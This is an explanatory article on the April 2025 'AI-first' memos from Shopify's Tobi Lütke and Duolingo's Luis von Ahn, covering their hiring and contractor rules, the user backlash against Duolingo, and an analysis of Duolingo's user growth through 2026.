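# Shopify's and Duolingo's 2025 "AI-first" memos and the public backlash

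## The two companies and Shopify's memo of April 2025

In April 2025, the heads of the technology companies Shopify and Duolingo each published a memo telling staff that they were expected to use artificial intelligence (AI) in their jobs. Under both memos, a team that wanted to hire another person would first have to show that AI could not do the work. Tobi Lütke, Shopify's co-founder and chief executive, published his memo before Duolingo's. Luis von Ahn of Duolingo followed later that month with a plan to make his company "AI-first", which made many of Duolingo's users furious.

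### What the two companies sell

Shopify, a Canadian company with headquarters in Ottawa, rents out software for running online shops. A potter who wants to sell mugs on the web, for example, can subscribe to get the pages, the checkout and the order records. Shopify calls such customers merchants. Its *Form 10-K* for 2024, the annual report it files with US regulators, uses the term for shops that pay for a subscription. Shopify (2025) counted more than 875 million people who bought from its merchants in 2024. Its revenue that year was $8.88 billion, of which subscriptions brought in $2.35 billion. The rest came from services to merchants, such as processing payments, which earn more when merchants sell more.

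Duolingo makes an app that teaches languages in short, game-like lessons. The app is free to use, and the company earns a little from free users through advertisements and small in-app purchases. Most of its money comes from subscribers, who supplied 83 per cent of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, according to Duolingo's *shareholder letter Q1 2025* (2025). The most expensive subscription, Duolingo Max, adds features that run on generative AI, including a video call with a cartoon character named Lily. Duolingo had 10.3 million paying subscribers at the end of March, and about 130 million people used the app in an average month.

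Investors most closely watch daily active users (DAU), the number of separate people who use the app or the learning part of the website on a given day, averaged over the quarter. Subscribers count only on days when they use it. Duolingo had 46.6 million daily active users in that first quarter, 49 per cent more than a year earlier.

Both memos refer repeatedly to headcount, the number of employees a company has. Contractors, whom a company pays for particular work such as writing or translating lessons, are not employees, so a company can drop them without reducing its headcount. Shopify's headcount was falling well before Lütke wrote to staff. The research and advisory firm Forrester reports in *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* that Shopify had 11,600 employees in 2022, 8,300 in 2023 and 8,100 at the end of 2024, in years when revenue grew by at least 21 per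 cent.

### What AI could do at work in spring 2025

Most office workers who used AI in the spring of 2025 used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which could draft an email, summarise a report or tidy up a paragraph. It could also state falsehoods fluently, which is known as hallucination, and Fortune's report on the memo noted that such errors had already led to some people losing their jobs. Programmers had stronger tools. Copilot and Cursor suggested code inside the editor, and Claude Code could take an instruction and change files by itself. Software that works through a task of many steps with little supervision is called an AI agent, and Forrester thought at the time that the promise of agents lay mostly in the future.

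BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can’t do the job* cited a 2023 study in which access to an AI tool raised customer support agents' productivity by 14 per cent on average. Novices improved by 34 per cent, while experienced staff saw no appreciable gain. Goldman (2025), in *Shopify is saying the quiet part out loud*, cited an October 2024 Pew Research survey in which 55 per cent of American workers rarely or never used chatbots at work and another 29 per cent had not heard of them.

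### How the memo became public

Lütke sent the memo to staff in March, on the 20th according to BetaKit, and posted it on X on 7 April. "I heard this internal memo of mine is being leaked right now", he wrote in the post, which TechSpot (2025) reproduced. In a note above the memo's text, he added that whoever was leaking it would presumably present it in bad faith.

Two versions of the memo are in circulation. Shopify's careers site hosts *Reflexive AI usage* (2025), which a line at the top describes as the full email. The version Lütke posted on X, which survives in reposts, is longer, and the extra paragraphs contain most of his reasoning. These paragraphs are almost certainly genuine, since PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site, quoted from them the day after the post.

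### The argument

Lütke argued that AI would take over some of the decisions and chores that keep people from starting a business, so more people would become merchants. Shopify could serve them well, he reasoned, only if its own staff were ahead in using AI. He therefore wrote the line quoted in most headlines: "Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify." "Reflexive" here means turning to AI out of habit in any task.

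In the summer of 2024, Lütke built a conference talk for employees with the help of AI agents and invited everyone to "tinker" with the technology. By March 2025 he had decided that the invitation had been "too much of a suggestion" and that people learn to use AI well only by using it a lot, so the memo made using it a requirement.

He then argued that AI, unlike most tools, multiplies what a skilled person can do. He wrote that some Shopify employees already contributed ten times what anyone had thought possible, that the tools had now become "10X themselves", and that he had seen such people get a hundred times the work done. He gave no measurements for either tenfold gain. Slator's *In Internal Memo, Shopify CEO Says AI Has Already Sped Up Translations 100x* reported that when a reader on X asked which tasks had sped up about a hundredfold, Lütke named translations, large-scale refactoring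 (reorganising existing code without changing what it does) and many internal processes. Slator, which covers the translation industry, could not tell what that meant for Shopify's own translation staff, many of whom still worked there.

A hundredfold speed-up on a first draft of a translation is believable, but it doesn't carry over to a whole job. If translation takes a fifth of someone's week and becomes a hundred times faster, the same week's work still takes 80.2 per cent as long as before, because the other four fifths haven't changed. The person can then do about 1.25 times as much. To do nearly 100 times as much, they would need AI to speed up almost everything they do.

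Lütke ended his argument with growth. In an earlier memo he had compared Shopify to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll, where the runners must keep running to stay in the same place. He now wrote that in a company growing 20 to 40 per cent a year, everyone, himself included, had to improve by at least that much each year "just to re-qualify". Taken literally, an employee should be 1.7 to 2.7 times as good after three years. With AI tools available, Lütke no longer found that rate of improvement "terribly ambitious".

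Shopify can grow at the rate Lütke described without each employee improving at that rate, because much of its income rises automatically with its merchants' sales. Those sales rose by 24 per cent in 2024, while revenue per employee, based on year-end headcounts, rose by about 29 per cent. A fast year for merchants is therefore weak evidence of how much any one programmer has improved.

### The six rules

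Under the heading "What This Means", Lütke set out what would change:

1. Everyone has to learn to use AI well. Staff were "welcome to try" opting out, but he could not see it working, and he called stagnation "slow-motion failure".
2. AI has to be part of the prototype phase of projects, the stage at which a team builds a rough version in order to learn from it. Shopify tracks its projects in a system nicknamed GSD, for "Get Shit Done". Lütke wanted AI exploration to dominate the early stage because a team could then put something usable in front of colleagues in a fraction of the time.
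3. Performance reviews and peer reviews will include questions about AI use. Lütke suspected that many people give up when their first prompt brings back a poor answer, and he thought comments from colleagues would help. He did not say how far the answers would affect pay or promotion.
4. Employees teach themselves and share what they learn. Shopify already supplied an internal chat site, several coding assistants and a gateway to models from different AI companies. Staff swapped prompts in Slack channels, and Lütke promised time for AI in the monthly business reviews.
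5. Teams that want more people or other resources must first show why they "cannot get what they want done using AI". He suggested that they picture their area with autonomous AI agents already on the team.
6. The rules apply to everyone, including Lütke and the other executives.

### The headcount rule

A manager who wants to hire normally has to show that there is too much work for the present team. Under the fifth item, Lütke's headcount rule, the manager must also show that AI can't do the extra work.

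A hypothetical team of six maintains the software that pays merchants their takings. Its manager wants a seventh engineer to cover 40 extra hours of work a week, with 25 spent on small bug fixes and 15 on dealing with banks. Before filing the request, the team hands the bug fixes to an AI coding tool for a month. The tool writes usable fixes, but the engineers spend 10 hours a week checking them. Dealing with banks still takes 15 hours, so the team has 25 hours of work a week that nobody is available to do. It can't ignore that much work, but there isn't enough to fill a job.

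The memo does not explain how to decide whether a manager has shown that AI can't do the work. Lütke did not say whether the manager's boss, the finance department or Lütke himself would judge the demonstration. He set no trial length or quality standard, and he did not specify whether AI has to fail outright or only do the work worse, or at a higher cost once checking is included. His remarks on prompting make the case harder to prove. If people often fail with AI because they give up too early, a reviewer can respond to any failed trial by telling the team to prompt better. Even a successful demonstration may become outdated within months if a stronger model comes out.

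Forrester objected that "you can't prove a negative." The objection loses most of its force on a lenient reading of the rule, under which a team would only have to try AI in earnest and report what happened. Lütke's remark that the question can lead to "really fun discussions" suggests something like this reading. Many journalists read the rule more strictly, and Slator thought Shopify looked ready to freeze hiring. The company's budget gives that reading some support. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, had told investors in February that headcount would stay "fairly flat" while the company kept recruiting AI specialists, according to *Shopify staff must use AI, Lütke says* (Hemmadi, 2025). The finance chief, Jeff Hoffmeister, said much the same at a Morgan Stanley event in March, according to *Shopify CEO says staffers need to prove jobs can't be done by AI*, a CNBC report republished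 by NBC DFW. Most teams could have expected few new posts in 2025 even without the memo, so the rule may have mattered mainly as a way of deciding who got them.

The rule covered new requests only. Lütke wrote nothing about dismissing existing employees or replacing contractors.

### Reception among executives and analysts

The memo spread quickly, mostly because of the headcount rule. Goldman, then Fortune's AI reporter, thought Lütke had said openly what other chief executives privately believed. Micha Kaufman, the head of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, agreed with the substance. He had just sent his roughly 1,000 employees a memo telling them that "AI is coming for your jobs" and that it made no sense to hire before they had learned to do more with what they had. He told Goldman that, judging from his meetings with other chief executives, this view was becoming the consensus.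 The Stack, a technology news site, quoted Jatin Chaudhary, the founder of a start-up network, who called Lütke's memo one of the clearest statements yet by a founder of how AI was changing work.

Others objected to making AI use compulsory. Andy McMahon, an AI engineer at Barclays, said on LinkedIn that the focus should be on outcomes and that something close to enforcement could be "counter-productive". Jonathan Gardiner, head of strategy at the logistics company Linfox, feared a culture in which everyone pretends to use AI and says only good things about it. The software engineer Kent Beck, in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, expected the order to fall short because new techniques, such as hybrid corn, have historically spread through personal and community ties, however good the technology was. The communications consultant Tom Corfman, in *How Shopify’s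 CEO delivered the AI mandate to workers*, credited Lütke with real enthusiasm but said he did not acknowledge employees' worries about AI, at a time when more than half of American workers told Pew they had such worries.

Forrester's criticism engaged most closely with the memo's content. Its analyst approved of Lütke's visible leadership, of learning on the job and of staff sharing prompts, but disagreed with Shopify's aim of making AI use a reflex. The analyst wanted employees to be "judicious, not reflexive", because a skilled user knows when not to use generative AI, and Forrester's own research found that many employees lacked that skill. The analyst also argued that talk of a hundredfold gain set the wrong expectation, since most assistants saved modest amounts of time, and that in Forrester's experience purely self-directed learning worked less well than a programme with some formal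 training. Forrester sells advice on this subject, so it had an interest in the last point.

On judgement, Lütke can fairly answer that people learn where AI fails by trying it on everything, and his memo did ask them to share losses as well as wins. This works best where failure is easy to see, as when code will not run. A wrong figure in a fluent summary is harder to notice, especially for someone who turns to AI by reflex.

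### Merchants and shoppers

Neither merchants nor shoppers seem to have mounted any protest against the memo. A search of sellers' forums, e-commerce newsletters and news coverage found mockery but no boycott. Members of Sellers Ask Sellers, a forum for online traders, discussed CNBC's story in the thread *Shopify CEO says staffers need to prove jobs can’t be done by AI*. One asked whether Lütke could prove that AI would not do his own job better, but nobody proposed leaving Shopify. Shopifreaks' *Shopify fully expects employees to use AI in their day-to-day work* (2025), a trade newsletter's summary a week after the post, did not mention angry merchants either. The search could easily have missed scattered complaints on social media, but probably not a campaign of any size.

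Shopify's customers did get angry about AI later in the year, over automated support that affected them directly. In September 2025, PPC Land described a merchant who had tried 20 times to get past Shopify's automated help and reach a person. The following month, *Shopify merchants left angry and confused as company goes big on AI support* (Sagan, 2025) reported similar complaints from businesses that paid for round-the-clock human help, and linked the change in support to the push for AI that Lütke had made public in April. However, the support chatbot dated from 2023, so it did not originate with the memo.

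Lütke had faced public anger before, over shops that Shopify hosted. *Shopify Powers a Racist Group’s Online Store. It’s Not the First Time* (Gilmore, 2026) recounts the outcries in 2017 over the far-right outlet Breitbart's shop and in February 2025 over a shop selling Kanye West's swastika T-shirts. In both cases, outsiders could see what was on sale and demand its removal. The memo, by contrast, changed how Shopify's employees worked but not the merchants' shops. Even merchants with a grievance found it hard to leave, and one who was looking for an alternative in September 2025 called the work of moving to another platform "insurmountable".

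## Duolingo's memo, the backlash and von Ahn's first clarifications, April to August 2025

Luis von Ahn sent his memo to all Duolingo staff on 28 April 2025, three weeks after Lütke posted his. Duolingo chose to share a screenshot of the email on LinkedIn, whereas Lütke had published his memo because of a leak. In the caption, quoted in PhilSTAR Life's *Duolingo to 'gradually' reduce contractors with AI-first strategy* (2025), the company promised to keep caring "deeply about its employees".

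### What von Ahn wrote

BusinessGhana's *Duolingo will replace contract workers with AI* reprinted the full memo. Von Ahn began by making official what he had already told staff in meetings: "Duolingo is going to be AI-first." He meant reorganising the company's work around AI. He did not think "minor tweaks to systems designed for humans" would be enough, and he expected to rebuild many processes from scratch.

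Von Ahn compared going AI-first to a decision Duolingo made in 2012, when it designed for phones first while other companies were building phone apps as companions to their websites. He credited that decision with winning the 2013 iPhone App of the Year award and with the word-of-mouth growth that followed. He now saw a similar shift, in which "the worst thing you can do is wait". The comparison is a fair argument for moving early but a weaker one for dropping contractors, because the move to phones changed where people took their lessons and had no obvious bearing on who wrote them.

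A language course needs a huge number of sentences, translations and exercises, and von Ahn's other main argument was that making them by hand "doesn't scale". Duolingo had recently replaced its slow manual process with one that ran on AI. He wrote that without AI, it would take decades to bring the content to more learners. He added that AI had made features such as Video Call possible, and that teaching as well as the best human tutors was now within reach.

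Von Ahn also accepted a cost. "We'd rather move with urgency and take occasional small hits on quality", he wrote, than go slowly and miss the moment. He then listed five "constructive constraints" to guide the change, which correspond only partly to Shopify's rules:

| Subject | Duolingo | Shopify |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | "We'll gradually stop using contractors to do work that AI can handle" | No rule |
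| Choosing recruits | AI use is part of what the company looks for | No rule |
| Performance reviews | AI use is part of what the company evaluates | Reviews include questions about AI use |
| Headcount | New posts only "if a team cannot automate more of their work" | New posts only after a team shows why AI can't do what it wants done |
| Ways of working | Most functions, such as engineering or marketing, get their own projects to change how they work | AI is part of the prototype phase of projects |

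Duolingo's headcount rule resembles Shopify's but is stricter if read literally. Lütke asked about the work a team wanted to get done, while von Ahn's wording covers everything the team already does. The hypothetical payments team at Shopify had 25 hours of work a week that neither its engineers nor AI could take on. Under Duolingo's wording, the manager would also have to look for savings in the rest of the team's week, and if AI could free 25 hours there, the team would get no new hire.

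Von Ahn promised employees training, mentorship and tools, while Lütke expected them to teach themselves. But only Lütke explicitly said that his requirements applied to himself and his executives.

The first constraint was the new one, and Merritt (2025), in *Duolingo CEO says he's getting rid of contract employees*, called it the biggest change. Shopify's headcount rule mostly affected people the company had not yet hired, whereas Duolingo publicly told its current contractors that it would stop using them as soon as AI could do their work. Von Ahn's reassurance later in the memo, "This isn't about replacing Duos with AI", did not cover contractors, since "Duos" is the company's name for its employees.

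### Contractors had been losing work since 2023

The policy predated the memo. Former contractors told The Washington Post (*Some Duolingo Workers Were Fired in Favor of AI*, 2024) about two waves of cuts in 2023. The first, in August, hit less popular courses, such as English for Russian speakers, and a larger one in December reached Spanish and Japanese. Duolingo told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024) that it had let go 10 per cent of its contractors at the end of 2023, in some cases because AI now helped with their tasks. Its spokesman, Sam Dalsimer, said it was "an oversimplification" to call AI the sole reason. He would not tell The Washington Post how many people had gone, so the number of jobs lost can't be calculated from the percentage.

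After earlier cuts to translators, Duolingo cut writers in October 2024, according to the journalist Brian Merchant, whose reporting TechCrunch summarised. A former contractor told Merchant that the 2025 policy was nothing new.

Benjamin Costello, a Russian-language translator from Baltimore who lost his contract in August 2023, gave the most detailed first-hand account. He told The Washington Post that Duolingo had at first assured contractors that AI would not replace them. Dalsimer said the company had tried to find every contractor another role, but Costello and a contractor who left in December both said they were offered none. Another worker recalled managers saying that some tests had gone well and that there might be less work. The managers didn't explain why and never mentioned AI, the worker said, but "we all assumed it was AI". Slator reported on a Reddit post in which a contract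 translator shared a screenshot of the email that ended the work. Two of the four translators on that team had gone.

All of these people lost their work before the memo, so their accounts are good evidence of how Duolingo had already been treating contractors, but not of how many more it dropped after April 2025.

### The 148 new courses

On 30 April, two days after the memo, Duolingo (2025) announced 148 new courses, more than doubling its catalogue. Von Ahn said in the announcement that the first 100 courses had taken about 12 years to make and the new ones about one. At the old average pace, 148 courses would have taken nearly 18 years, so his claim of "decades" was only a mild exaggeration.

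AI was not the only reason for the speed-up. Duolingo's staff now build one base course for a language, such as Korean, and adapt it for speakers of dozens of other languages. Reusing a course would save a lot of time even if people did all the translating. The new courses also mostly covered beginner levels, with harder material to follow.

The launch made Duolingo's seven most popular languages other than English available in all 28 of the app's interface languages. Speakers of Tamil, Bengali or Thai, many of whom could previously use Duolingo only to learn English, could now study Japanese or French. For them, the alternative to an AI-assisted course with some mistakes was probably no course at all. English speakers gained much less because the expansion was aimed at speakers of other languages. The loudest critics were largely not the main beneficiaries, judging by von Ahn's later statement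 to investors that the backlash had hurt user growth almost entirely among young people in the United States and Canada.

### The backlash in May

Duolingo's users could leave by deleting an app, which is easier than rebuilding a Shopify store elsewhere. Duolingo had also made millions of people fond of its mascot, a green owl named Duo, through jokes and stunts on social media. Earlier in 2025 it had pretended to kill him off. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, took the response to such stunts as a sign that people cared about the owl. Angry users could now complain on the same social media accounts.

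The first complaints appeared under the LinkedIn post. *Duolingo’s CEO outlined his plan to become an ‘AI-first’ company* (Braun, 2025) quotes one commenter who wrote, "AI first means people last". Another called the plan a disaster and promised to cancel a subscription.

By 1 May the protest had spread to X and TikTok, where users began giving up their streaks, the number of days in a row they had practised. Some users keep a streak going for years, and Duolingo's business depends on that daily habit. Know Your Meme's *Duolingo's "AI-First" Controversy* recorded a post of 2 May by someone who was deleting the app after 784 days of Spanish. A cartoon about the controversy, posted on TikTok the same day, drew roughly 9 million plays in three days, and other users called for a mass unfollowing of Duolingo's accounts. Tangermann reported in *Duolingo CEO Expresses Astonishment That People Were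 Mad* that people on TikTok said they would delete the app despite streaks of several years.

Von Ahn first responded on 2 May, in an interview with Bloomberg. He said people had misunderstood him, but confirmed that Duolingo was already not hiring contractors for most of the work AI could do, so the memo's first constraint described current practice.

People also posted many comments on Duolingo's own pages. Ivanova (2025) reported in *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments* that the most popular reply to a video of a baby owl asking its mother for a cookie was "mama may I have real people running the company".

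On Saturday 17 May, Duolingo removed every post from its TikTok and Instagram accounts, leaving only the words "gonefornow123" and some dead-rose emojis, according to ContentGrip's *Duolingo goes dark on social*. The accounts had 16.7 million and 4.6 million followers respectively (Price, 2025, *Duolingo wipes social media accounts and hints at AI backtrack*). On 20 May a cryptic video about the AI policy appeared. The takeover's main character was a three-eyed owl in a hoodie, and the old posts were back by 26 May, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Duolingo goes rogue amid 'AI-first' backlash*. Von Ahn also appeared in a TikTok video opposite a masked figure and explained that AI would let the company reach more people.

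The blackout may have been a retreat, a stunt or both. In *Duolingo deleted their Instagram and TikTok posts after getting backlash over AI* (2025), YPulse suspected that the company was trying to win young people back through humour. YPulse also reported that Duolingo had lost more than 400,000 TikTok followers, which is a little over 2 per cent of its following there.

During the backlash, a podcast interview gave critics something else to quote. Von Ahn had told the hosts of *No Priors* that he wasn't sure there was anything computers couldn't teach. Schools would survive, he said, "because you still need childcare". *Duolingo CEO says AI is a better teacher than humans* (Ivanova, 2025) reported the remark and his reasoning on 20 May. He argued that a teacher with 30 pupils can't give each of them individual attention, whereas a computer can track exactly what each one is good and bad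 at. He expected the change to be slow, and he thought well-produced videos might suit history better than Duolingo's drills. But when the host asked whether he pictured schools as childcare where everybody was "Duolingo-ing", he replied that it would be "something like that". The context makes the remark less flippant, but a teacher could still reasonably take offence.

### Jobs, lessons and motives

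Critics made at least three complaints, and the evidence for them differs. The complaint about jobs was sound, though the scale of the cuts was in doubt. Duolingo had let contractors go, had acknowledged that AI was part of the reason, and had now said it would keep doing so.

The evidence that the lessons were getting worse is weaker. Costello went back to the course he used to write for and found "tons and tons of errors", but he had lost his job to the policy. A worker still at Duolingo told The Washington Post that the AI-generated material contractors were reviewing fell short of the company's standard, but reviewers see drafts before anyone has corrected them. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Duolingo's learning experts direct all AI content and hold it to rigorous standards. None of them gave error rates from before and after the change, which would settle the matter. Learners still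 had some reason to worry. Von Ahn had told them to expect small hits on quality, and a beginner would not know if a lesson gave the wrong pronunciation of a Japanese character, since many have several depending on the word.

The third complaint was that Duolingo had adopted the policy for money. Costello believed so, and EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, summed up von Ahn's position as a willingness to accept lower quality in exchange for speed. Von Ahn presented the policy as a way to serve more learners. The two motives are compatible, because a company that produces courses more cheaply can offer more of them and also keep more of its revenue. Von Ahn did not mention savings in the memo, which probably made readers more suspicious.

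### The LinkedIn post of 22 May

More than three weeks after the memo, von Ahn wrote on LinkedIn that leaders should be clear and that he had not been clear enough. "I do not see AI as replacing what our employees do", he wrote, adding that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before. He described AI as a tool to speed up work "at the same or better level of quality" and promised workshops, advisory councils and time for experiments.

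The change was much smaller than the 180-degree turn Ivanova called it. Von Ahn had already written in April that the plan wasn't about replacing Duos. The one real shift was his promise that the quality of work would be at least as good as before. Davis (2025), in *‘Continuing to Hire’*, noted that he was still committed to being AI-first. The hiring claim is also compatible with the headcount rule, since less than a month was too little time for the rule to affect recruitment noticeably. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *Luis von Ahn on LinkedIn*, judged that the post "really isn't saying very much".

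None of the passages that these writers quoted from the post mentions contractors, although most of the anger was about them. Von Ahn could keep every promise in the post and still do everything the first constraint described. For example, if a company with 800 employees and 200 contractors ended 150 of the contracts because AI could do the work, 150 people would lose their work, but the company would have laid off no employees and its headcount would still be 800.

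### The Financial Times interview in June

In early June von Ahn told the Financial Times that he "did not expect the amount of blowback". He thought critics imagined a Duolingo with no employees, run by "a massive AI". He attributed much of the reaction to a general fear of losing work to AI, and said other technology companies were doing similar things but Duolingo had been open about it.

The memo's being public can't fully explain the backlash, because Lütke's memo was just as public and contained a similar headcount rule, yet Shopify's customers did not organise a boycott. Duolingo's memo also included the promise about contractors, who wrote the kind of lessons the company sold, and its customers could easily leave.

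The interview softened the headcount rule. Von Ahn called the policy "just a mind shift that people first try AI", and said it was fine if AI did not solve the problem, according to Quartz's *Duolingo's CEO says workers need a 'mind shift' about AI*. On that reading, a team would only have to make an honest attempt to use AI before asking for another person, whereas the memo had required that the team be unable to automate more of its work.

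He also finally addressed the contractors, saying that Duolingo no longer needed a "very small number of hourly contractors" who did repetitive tasks, and that many of them would probably be offered other contract work. This confirmed the first constraint but made it sound minor. He gave no figure and, by saying "probably", avoided committing the company to offering other work. Costello and the contractor who left in December had already disputed a similar assurance.

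### The statements of August

On Duolingo's 6 August earnings call (Duolingo, 2025), von Ahn told analysts that he had "said some stuff" about AI without giving enough context. To improve the mood on its social media, the company had stopped publishing its edgier posts. He said this had worked, though the milder posts were less likely to go viral.

Von Ahn repeated the apology later that month in an interview with the New York Times (Coacci, 2025, *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo 'did not give enough context'*). "This was on me," he said, and added, "We've never laid off any full-time employees. We don't plan to." He expected each person to accomplish more, with no reduction in staff, and described Friday-morning sessions in which teams experimented with AI.

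The record of the earlier cuts doesn't contradict the claim about full-time employees. Critics who were angry about contractors had also heard it before. Duolingo told Bloomberg in January 2024 that the December 2023 cuts affected no full-time employees, as Campaign Asia's *Duolingo offboards translation contractors; Workers allege AI replacement* reported at the time.

Von Ahn also said the memo had not been controversial inside the company, and that outsiders had assumed it was "just for profit", according to Quartz. Davis had reported in May that some employees and contract workers were unhappy, but did not name any. Von Ahn's LinkedIn post mentioned follow-up conversations with staff, so at least some of them seem to have had questions.

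Von Ahn now said that the number of contractors "has gone up and down depending on needs". That may well describe Duolingo's past, but it doesn't fit his April memo, which said the company would gradually stop using contractors for any work AI could do. When needs fluctuate, a company may call a translator back once work picks up, but under the memo, contractors would lose more of their work as AI improved. He never said he had changed his mind about this. By the end of August he had not publicly withdrawn any of the memo's five constraints. The first he is known to have dropped was the one on performance reviews, as Fortune (2026) reported the following April.

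## What the backlash cost Duolingo, August 2025 to December 2026

Duolingo kept growing during the backlash, but more slowly. Yearly growth in daily active users fell from 49 per cent in the quarter before the memo to 40 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, according to Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q2 2025* (2025). It kept falling until early 2026.

| Quarter | Daily active users | Growth on a year earlier | Users added in the year |
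|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 46.6 million | 49% | 15.3 million |
| Q2 2025 | 47.7 million | 40% | 13.6 million |
| Q3 2025 | 50.5 million | 36% | 13.4 million |
| Q4 2025 | 52.7 million | 30% | 12.2 million |
| Q1 2026 | 56.5 million | 21% | 9.9 million |
| Q2 2026 | 58.7 million | 23% | 11.0 million |
| Q3 2026 | 64.9 million | 29% | 14.4 million |

In its February 2026 letter to shareholders (*Form 8-K/A*, 2026), Duolingo forecast user growth of about 20 per cent for the year. Growth has exceeded that forecast in every quarter since. All these figures come from Duolingo's own analytics platform, and no outside party has validated them.

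The company's income showed no sign of a boycott. Revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $252.3 million, 41 per cent more than a year before. Revenue reacts slowly to cancellations because most subscriptions last a year and Duolingo spreads each payment over the term. Someone who paid $96 in January and deleted the app in May would still add $8 to revenue in June. Bookings, which count what customers pay during the quarter, react at once, and they also rose by 41 per cent. The number of paying subscribers rose from 10.3 million to 10.9 million. Some people probably cancelled in protest, but new subscribers more than replaced them.

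### How many users the memo could have cost

Duolingo had 34.1 million daily users in the second quarter of 2024. If annual user growth had stayed at 49 per cent, the company would have had about 50.8 million a year later, 3.1 million more than it did.

That gap overstates the memo's effect, because growth was already slowing. It had fallen from 59 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 49 per cent, a little over three percentage points a quarter. If that trend had continued, growth would have been about 46 per cent, and measured against that rate the gap is 2 million. The first quarter of 2025 was also hard to match, because Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q1 2026* (2026) credits the "Dead Duo" campaign, in which the company pretended to kill its mascot, with helping growth in that quarter.

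The company's own forecast is a better baseline, since it should already have allowed for ordinary slowing. Duolingo had told investors to expect growth of 40 to 45 per cent. Growth at the top of that range would have given it 1.7 million more daily users than it had, and growth in the middle 0.9 million more. The actual figure matched the bottom of the range, and Duolingo described the result as "in line with our expectations". But on the August earnings call, von Ahn blamed the backlash for growth coming in at the low end. A loss of between a few hundred thousand and 2 million daily users seems plausible, which is at most about 4 per cent of the total.

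Many of those missing users may never have deleted anything. On the call, von Ahn mostly blamed marketing, saying that young people in the United States and Canada were seeing fewer viral posts from Duolingo. Average monthly users fell from 130.2 million to 128.3 million between the first and second quarters. That fits his account, since funny videos mostly attract casual users, but it also fits the end of the Dead Duo campaign. The marketing problem seems to have lasted into the autumn. In AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 Duolingo Inc Earnings Call* (2025), a transcript of the November call, an analyst asked how close the company was to "getting back on track in terms of marketing in the US".

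No independent public figures on downloads, deletions or ratings seem to show how many people left Duolingo because of the memo. Farewell videos on TikTok prove that some did. Weekly deletions by country would allow a much better estimate, but Duolingo has not published them.

Quarterly changes in daily users give a rough idea of when the damage happened. Duolingo added only 1.1 million daily users between the first and second quarters of 2025, compared with about 2.8 million in the same period of 2024. Between the second and third quarters it added 2.8 million, close to the 3 million it added a year earlier. The damage seems to have begun in the spring and largely stopped by the summer, as one would expect if the memo was responsible.

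The memo is a poor explanation for the slower growth that followed. Duolingo added 2.2 million users in the fourth quarter, down from about 3.4 million a year earlier, although the backlash had long since died down. Adding back 1.7 million users lost in the spring would raise fourth-quarter growth only from 30 to 34 per cent, still 15 percentage points below the rate before the memo.

### Energy and other friction

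In April 2025, the same month as the memo, Duolingo began replacing Hearts, its limit on how long people could practise for free, with a new limit called Energy. Free users used to lose a heart for each wrong answer, so someone who made no mistakes could keep going. With Energy, every exercise uses a unit, whether the answer is right or wrong, though several correct answers in a row earn some back.

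Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a user starts with 25 units, uses one per exercise, and gets 2 back after every five correct answers in a row. A learner who never gets five in a row has to stop after 25 exercises. A perfect learner has to stop after nearly 40, whereas Hearts would have let them continue. The change was therefore worst for the most accurate free users, while beginners, who make more mistakes, may have been better off.

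Duolingo called Energy "a carrot, not a stick" and reported that on iPhones and iPads it had increased daily users, time spent learning well, and the share of users who subscribed. The company runs hundreds of A/B tests, which compare users who get a change with users who don't. If its test of Energy was sound, Energy can't have driven away many existing users in the short run.

But an A/B test can miss slower damage. If the new limit annoys a user and she stops recommending the app, the friends who never install it don't appear in either group. This matters because word of mouth has always been Duolingo's main source of growth. The company seems to have recognised the problem. When it moved staff on to word-of-mouth growth in 2026, von Ahn wrote that they would have to create new metrics and ways of experimenting.

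In February 2026 Duolingo attributed the slowdown partly to its size and partly to friction, meaning features such as extra advertisements and subscription prompts that make the free app more tiresome so that more people pay. It estimated that limiting friction would reduce its 2026 bookings by more than $50 million. On that month's earnings call, von Ahn conceded that friction had been the fastest way to make more money from users but had slowed user growth, according to Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication.

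This admission is strong evidence because it was embarrassing and expensive to make. But the company didn't single out Energy, and it said it had been adding friction for years. Annoyance that builds gradually explains a long slide better than a nine-point drop in a single quarter. The effects of the memo and Energy in that quarter are hard to separate. Comparing free users with subscribers in the United States would help, since both groups could read the memo but only free users faced the new limit.

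### Size, AI-made lessons and chatbots

Part of the slowdown came from measuring growth against a larger starting number. Duolingo added about 15.3 million daily users in the year to the first quarter of 2025. If it had kept adding 15.3 million a year, growth would still have fallen to 45 per cent in the second quarter and 38 per cent in the fourth. That accounts for more than half of the fall from 49 to 30 per cent over 2025. The number of users added each year also fell, which accounts for the rest.

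There is also little evidence for critics' suspicion that AI-made lessons were driving learners away. Duolingo published 20,500 course units, or groups of lessons, in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 7,100 a quarter in 2025 and 1,800 a quarter in 2024. If this material had put off large numbers of learners, growth should have worsened as it spread, but growth picked up. Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q2 2026* (2026) also reports that a record 84 per cent of its recently active users came back the next day. These figures don't prove that the lessons are good, because people can keep returning to a game that teaches them badly, and many of the new units were for advanced learners or less popular courses that most users never see.

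Investors had a different worry about AI. According to Insider Monkey's investment commentary *The Market Called Duolingo an AI Casualty. Its Users Just Said Otherwise*, Duolingo had become the market's favourite example of a business that free AI tutoring would make obsolete. Some people presumably do practise French with a chatbot instead of using Duolingo. But chatbots improved a great deal between early 2025 and late 2026, and Duolingo's growth still recovered in the second half of that period, so competition from chatbots at most slowed the recovery.

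### The recovery in 2026

Growth rose from 21 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 23 per cent in the second. *Duolingo Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported 29 per cent for the third. Duolingo had stopped prioritising friction by then, so the recovery gives some support to the view that friction had been holding growth back. *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026) reports that, on the November call, von Ahn credited most of the growth to product improvements that kept people coming back. He promised not to add friction for free users, which is a weaker promise than removing existing friction.

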